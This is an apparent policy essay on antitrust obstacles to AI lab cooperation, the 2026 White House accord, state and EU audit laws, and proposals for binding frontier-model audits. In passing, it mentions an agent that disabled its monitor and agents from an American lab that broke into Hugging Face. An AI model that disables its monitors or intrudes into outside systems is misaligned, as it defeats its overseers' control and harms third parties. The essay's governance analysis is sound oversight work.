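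The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about these risks and help each other address them. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first described the risk and the restriction to the Justice Department in writing. A similar proposal from June, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have protected exchanges of information about coordinating such delays, while the Senate bill, from July, would protect the agreements themselves.

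The bill has several safeguards. If a customer sued a lab, the lab would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. No more than an insubstantial part of its conduct could serve any other purpose. Labs that receive information would need internal controls on its use. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

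The bill's treatment of delays is weaker. The labs would have to notify the Justice Department, but they wouldn't need its approval or have to wait for a reply. The notice would stay secret, so customers might never learn why every lab had postponed its next model. The bill explicitly warns that it doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up a market, but the warning applies only to exchanges of information. An agreement to do any of these would also be unlikely to pass the purpose test, however.

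That test could cause trouble for honest labs too. When labs share information to stop distillation, they protect both national security and their own sales. A customer's lawyer could argue that protecting sales was more than an insubstantial part of the purpose. Because the exemption is a defence that labs must prove, it might also take a long time for a judge to decide whether it applied.

An exemption may not last, either. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Congress extended the 2015 law in February 2026, but only until the end of September. Labs that rely on it to share attack indicators need to check whether it is still in force.

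### Whether antitrust law is the real obstacle

Just Security calls fear of antitrust law a central reason why labs don't cooperate more. The best evidence comes from Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, who told Congress that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Employees of leading labs often cite their lawyers' worries at off-the-record meetings. The Institute for Law & AI predicted in 2024 that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious company lawyers would be unlikely to allow much contact between ordinary employees of different labs. Anthropic has asked for clarity about whether and how labs can work together on safety standards.

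Most of this comes from people who want the law changed. Meserole speaks for the labs, and the *Just Security* article was written by members of the Law Reform Institute, which helped the bill's sponsors with its contents. They may still be right. The agencies, which had no wish to weaken their own powers, found the same hesitation about sharing cybersecurity information in 2014. Felstead adds that fear can prevent an exchange that a court would have allowed, because a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of a lawsuit even if they expect to win.

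Others think the labs exaggerate the legal risk. Miller, a practising antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The labs' own conduct supports this. Six of them signed the Forum's agreement after the collaboration guidelines were withdrawn, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models a few months later. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI was also working with Anthropic and Google by September 2026. None of the three had an antitrust exemption.

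Some critics go further and argue that the labs want an exemption for their own benefit. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Ferguson, the FTC chair, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He worried that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let the established companies cooperate. By October the Trump administration was calling the labs' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

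Leading labs could form a cartel through an agreement on testing. Suppose three of them agree to hold back any model above a certain level of ability for six months of tests. They can keep selling their current models with less fear that one of the three will suddenly offer something better. If they persuade the government to impose the same wait on everyone, a smaller lab with a better model can't overtake them either. Even if the tests are worthwhile and the labs sincerely believe in them, customers would have less choice.

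In *Buist v. Anthropic*, a class action of 18 September 2026, four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) of having already agreed to slow down. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they say this made their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs use Amodei's call for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one as evidence of intent.

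No court appears to have ruled on the case yet. Public support for slowing down is not a binding agreement, and the plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made one. But the lawsuit shows that the labs' fear of being sued by their customers is reasonable, and that guidance from federal agencies wouldn't remove it. Companies may also respond by saying less in public about how they cooperate.

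The two sides are often talking about different things. The sceptics mostly object to an exemption for slowing development, where the law is an obstacle. Supporters of the bill point to cases such as distillation, where labs want to share technical information and agree on a response. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about agreements between competitors to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but the most common view was that guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another thought that agencies should not trade competition against other benefits, and preferred guidance because it is easier to withdraw than a law.

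Antitrust law is a poor excuse for withholding warnings about a jailbreak or an agent that disabled its monitor. Labs have other reasons to withhold such warnings, including fear of embarrassment and of lawsuits from victims, and no lab has publicly identified a warning that its antitrust lawyers stopped. To test whether antitrust law is what holds them back, labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a narrow scheme for sharing incident reports that excludes discussion of release dates. If they got a favourable letter and still sent few warnings, fear of antitrust law would no longer explain much of their silence.

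## Making audits and disclosure binding

A favourable letter from the Justice Department would let labs exchange warnings but wouldn't require them to. A lab that invites an auditor in could also end the arrangement, for example after an embarrassing report or a change of chief executive.

A lab that accepts an audit bears costs that a rival can avoid by refusing. Suppose two labs are about to release similar models and a proper audit would take a month. If only one waits, some of its customers may sign yearly contracts with the other. If the law makes both wait, neither loses customers to the other, and each gives up only a month's sales of the new model.

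In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised the Biden White House that outsiders would help test their models before release. They invited some testers, but two and a half years later Brundage and colleagues still knew of no full audit of a frontier lab.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The text runs to fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should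 set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
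4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but committed to them regardless. There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

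Meta, one of the companies, wrote the first draft of the accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Zuckerberg had the idea while talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and circulated a text before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

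Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have joined both the accord and the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. Stan lists them:

| What each company will do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on model safety | 31 December 2026 |
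| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The order of these dates is awkward because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The auditor could spend January commenting on the draft standards, but it would then be auditing against standards it had helped write.

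### What the accord leaves open

The accord doesn't define a qualified auditor or set a date for finishing the audit, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with almost anyone on 31 December. The scope is also vague enough that a lab could take "deployment" to mean public release and leave out the agents its own staff use. The auditor's report goes to a committee of the lab's board, and the lab doesn't have to show it to anyone else.

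Desai warns that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. In one of her examples, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She also worries that a developer may respond to an unwelcome finding by disputing it or trying to narrow the scope. She proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of business ties before the work begins, and an outside check on the assessor's quality.

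Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but anyone can see the gap by reading the accord. The six companies could also close much of it themselves by publishing details of each audit when they announce the contract: the auditor's name, its other business with the lab, the access it will have, and the audit's scope and finishing date.

In October, the task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its 120 days run out in February 2027. One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. A lab that falsely advertised an independent audit could therefore face legal action, though a lab that hired no auditor would not.

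### The laws in force and the bills behind them

Congress has passed no law requiring audits of frontier labs, and the federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Democratic leaders support a bill, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

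For now, the binding rules come from American states and the European Union.

| Rule | Who is covered | Who picks the auditor | What is disclosed, and to whom | If a lab refuses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | The lab | Audit results, under the law's publication rules; safety framework and risk summaries to the public | It breaks state law | Enacted in 2026 |
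| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; the heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Nobody, since it requires no audit | Safety framework and release reports to the public; serious incidents and summaries of internal risks to the state | A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
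| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors, not labs | Whoever hires one, from a state register | The auditor's registration, to the state | Nothing, since labs have no duty to hire an auditor | Enacted in 2026; standards still to come |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | The lab | A report on each model to the EU's AI Office; a public summary where needed | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act | Code published in July 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

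#### California's disclosure law

SB 53 lets developers decide how to manage their risks but requires them to publish their decisions in a framework. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a lab promises in its framework to admit outside evaluators, the state can enforce that promise. The lab can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes and explains the change.

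According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use, because legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The law does less to check whether that evidence is true. A developer must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it can lawfully answer that none were. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Ziosi thinks California still needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents. The need for fuller incident reports has become more pressing since officials decided that the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold.

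This field is small. Since working on the paper, one contributor has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.

The fines are small for a large company. A lab with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same lab would be $1.5 billion. Fines for several violations could add up in California, and a public lawsuit by the state might hurt more than the fine. But a $1 million fine wouldn't deter a lab that expected to lose $100 million by delaying a model.

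#### Audits in Illinois, auditors in California and Virginia

Illinois has the clearest audit requirement. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that developers must have an independent audit every year, and that the law also has rules on access and on keeping and publishing the results. The Coalition is an advocacy group that helped shape the law by suggesting wording for the bill.

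The Illinois law stops labs from refusing audits, but they can still shop for lenient auditors. Factories in Gujarat also had to be audited and could choose their own auditors before the experiment there. With only small changes to the law, Illinois could reduce this risk by paying a second team to recheck a sample of each year's audits.

California has started with the auditors. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. If the state defines "audit" broadly, evaluators such as METR, which is based in Berkeley, will have to register. If the definition is narrow, a careless firm could avoid registering by calling its work an evaluation.

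Virginia is further behind. Its HB 797 orders a legislative commission to study how the state should license such organisations, and Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a licensing bill early in 2027.

#### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks. These duties apply to models that could cause large-scale harm, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could do so. A code of practice explains how to comply. Signing it is optional, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the European Commission another adequate way of meeting the duties. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

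Under that chapter, a signatory tests the model itself and also has qualified independent evaluators test it. It can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

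The second exception is sensible when evaluators are so scarce, but a lab could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office would have to examine the terms the lab offered as well as its failure to find an evaluator. The code also deals mainly with evaluating models, so it doesn't require anything like the company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues want.

Unlike any American state under these laws, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model for them. The lab then neither chooses the evaluator nor decides whether to grant it access.

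### One finding under four sets of rules

If an auditor discovers that a research team ran its agents outside the company's monitor for two months and that nothing went wrong, the rules determine who hears about it.

Under the accord, the auditor would report to the board committee, which should make sure that the monitor covers the team's agents. The accord would not require anyone to tell outsiders.

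In Illinois, the yearly audit should include the finding if the lab's framework requires the lab to monitor all agents. If the framework mentions only "appropriate" monitoring, the auditor might conclude that the lab had complied.

SB 53 wouldn't require the lab to report a gap that had caused no serious incident. But if the lab had published a statement that it monitored every agent, the state could fine it for breaking its framework or misleading the public. SB 53 could also protect an employee who reported the gap as a serious danger to public safety.

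Under the European code, the outside evaluators would probably test the model and might never look at the monitor. If they did find the gap, their report could go to the AI Office with the other material on that model. The Office could then ask further questions, backed by the threat of a fine.

None of these rules would reliably bring a near miss like this to the attention of other labs, which could have the same gap.

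### What the industry proposes

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is private and funded by its members. It writes rules, sends its own examiners into firms, and can fine firms or expel them from the business. Brokers don't choose their examiners, so an AI standards body that worked the same way would fix the main defect of the Illinois law.

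FINRA can do this only because the government backs it. The law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reportedly want to set up by early 2027 would have no government oversight, and a lab that disliked its findings could leave.

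Government oversight can also protect an industry body from antitrust claims. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court let a broker sue the exchange for ordering its members to cut off his telephone lines, partly because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court exempted the exchange's fixed commission rates from antitrust law because the SEC supervised them. A standards body run by three competitors would be more like the exchange in *Silver*, particularly if it punished a lab that ignored its rules.

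FINRA is also much larger, with more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. A body with six labs as members might get a sixth of its budget from the lab it was investigating. It would need fixed fees that a lab couldn't withhold and a board with a majority from outside the industry.

Amodei wants Congress to act. In his November essay, Amodei outlined five principles for a law, at about the same time as he was warning, in Stanton's account, that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. He had signed the accord two months earlier, so he evidently sees it as a first step. The principles go from measures that some states already have to ones that no American law contains:

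| Principle | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | SB 53 and the similar state laws |
| Testing and auditing | Illinois's yearly audit; the European code's outside tests |
| Embedded evaluators | None; labs host them by choice |
| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement | None |
| Pacing the frontier | None |

The first three would give the public and the government more information about what labs are doing, and the last two would restrict what labs may build. Amodei presents all five as an early outline and describes Anthropic's recent measures as first steps towards following it voluntarily. He also writes that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his earlier call for embedded evaluators. This overstates the similarity, because an auditor could meet the accord's third commitment without having an employee's access or a desk at the lab.

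Few others seem ready to adopt the plan. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A law with only the first three principles would probably attract more support, since the accord's signatories have already accepted outside auditors and the idea of eventual legislation.

### Would binding rules protect the largest companies?

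An audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderately thorough audit at roughly $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a lab with $500 million and 10% for a start-up with $10 million. The start-up would also have to take engineers off other work to answer the auditor's questions. Desai accepts that there will be gaps in the market if small firms can't afford assessments, and wants the requirements to match the risk.

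Laws usually use thresholds to spare small companies. SB 53's heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue, which exempts most start-ups. But a small company could copy a stronger model by distillation and offer many of the same dangerous abilities while staying below thresholds for revenue or computing power. Legislators could add a test of what the model can do, but someone would have to run it before knowing whether the duties applied.

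The more serious worry is that large companies will write the rules. Meta's chief executive drafted the accord, and the signatories have agreed to meet to set the standards. These companies could choose requirements that their own staff already satisfy but a newcomer would need years to meet. Requiring government approval of the standards, as with FINRA's rules, would make this harder. So would giving small developers and independent evaluators seats on the body that writes them.

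Speed limits would protect the leaders much more than audits would. A newcomer that passes an audit can still overtake Anthropic, but a speed limit may prevent that. People who fear entrenchment therefore have good reason to support an audit law even if they oppose some of Amodei's principles.

### Would audits become box-ticking?

A lab that must be audited every year will learn what the auditor checks. Staff may then spend their time producing the right documents instead of making the monitor work, and auditors may prefer a checklist because nobody can blame them for following it.

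AI is especially prone to this because nobody has a good checklist yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology writes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain notoriously difficult to build, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most or how they might arise. If a legislature wrote today's tests into law, labs could still be training their models to pass them long after the tests stopped being useful.

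The need to protect their reputations doesn't always make auditors careful, though supporters of audits often argue that it does. Transparency Coalition supports that argument with the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after fraud came out at the energy company Enron. But Andersen had approved Enron's books despite the risk to its reputation. It had earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing in 2000 and about $27 million for other work.

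Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up a public board to inspect auditors and stopped them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. These rules are a better answer to the objection than reputation is. An AI audit law could do the same. It could also specify the auditor's access, independence and right to publish, while leaving a technical body to update the tests, and require each audit to include some checks the lab doesn't know about beforehand, such as a surprise drill or planted flaws.

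Binding audits would still involve some box-ticking, but even a checklist can reveal that a lab has no list of its agents or that nobody is on duty at night. A lab that refuses all audits avoids having these problems exposed.

### What about labs in other countries?

Illinois can't audit AI labs in China. One objection to binding audits is that if they slow American labs but not Chinese ones, companies that nobody outside China can inspect will take the lead.

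European law applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based, so a Chinese lab that wants European customers has to meet the same duties as OpenAI. The law is less effective when a lab publishes its weights, because people can keep downloading copies from other sites after a regulator has acted against the lab. Published weights do allow anyone to test the model without asking the lab, with its safeguards removed if necessary. But outsiders still can't see how the lab trained the model, or whether the company is already using a stronger one internally.

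How long audits delay a release also depends on how a law arranges them. An embedded evaluator can follow a model during training and finish most of the work before release, so the delay may be short. Speed limits, by contrast, are meant to slow labs down. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and wants export controls on chips to continue while the United States seeks an understanding with China. If those controls failed to hold Chinese labs back, his case for a speed limit would be much weaker, but his case for audits would hardly change. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American lab, and an American audit law would have covered that lab whatever China did.

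Countries may agree to share warnings about AI incidents before they agree to cross-border audits. Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't let either country check that the other is reporting everything, but it requires much less of them than letting in each other's inspectors.
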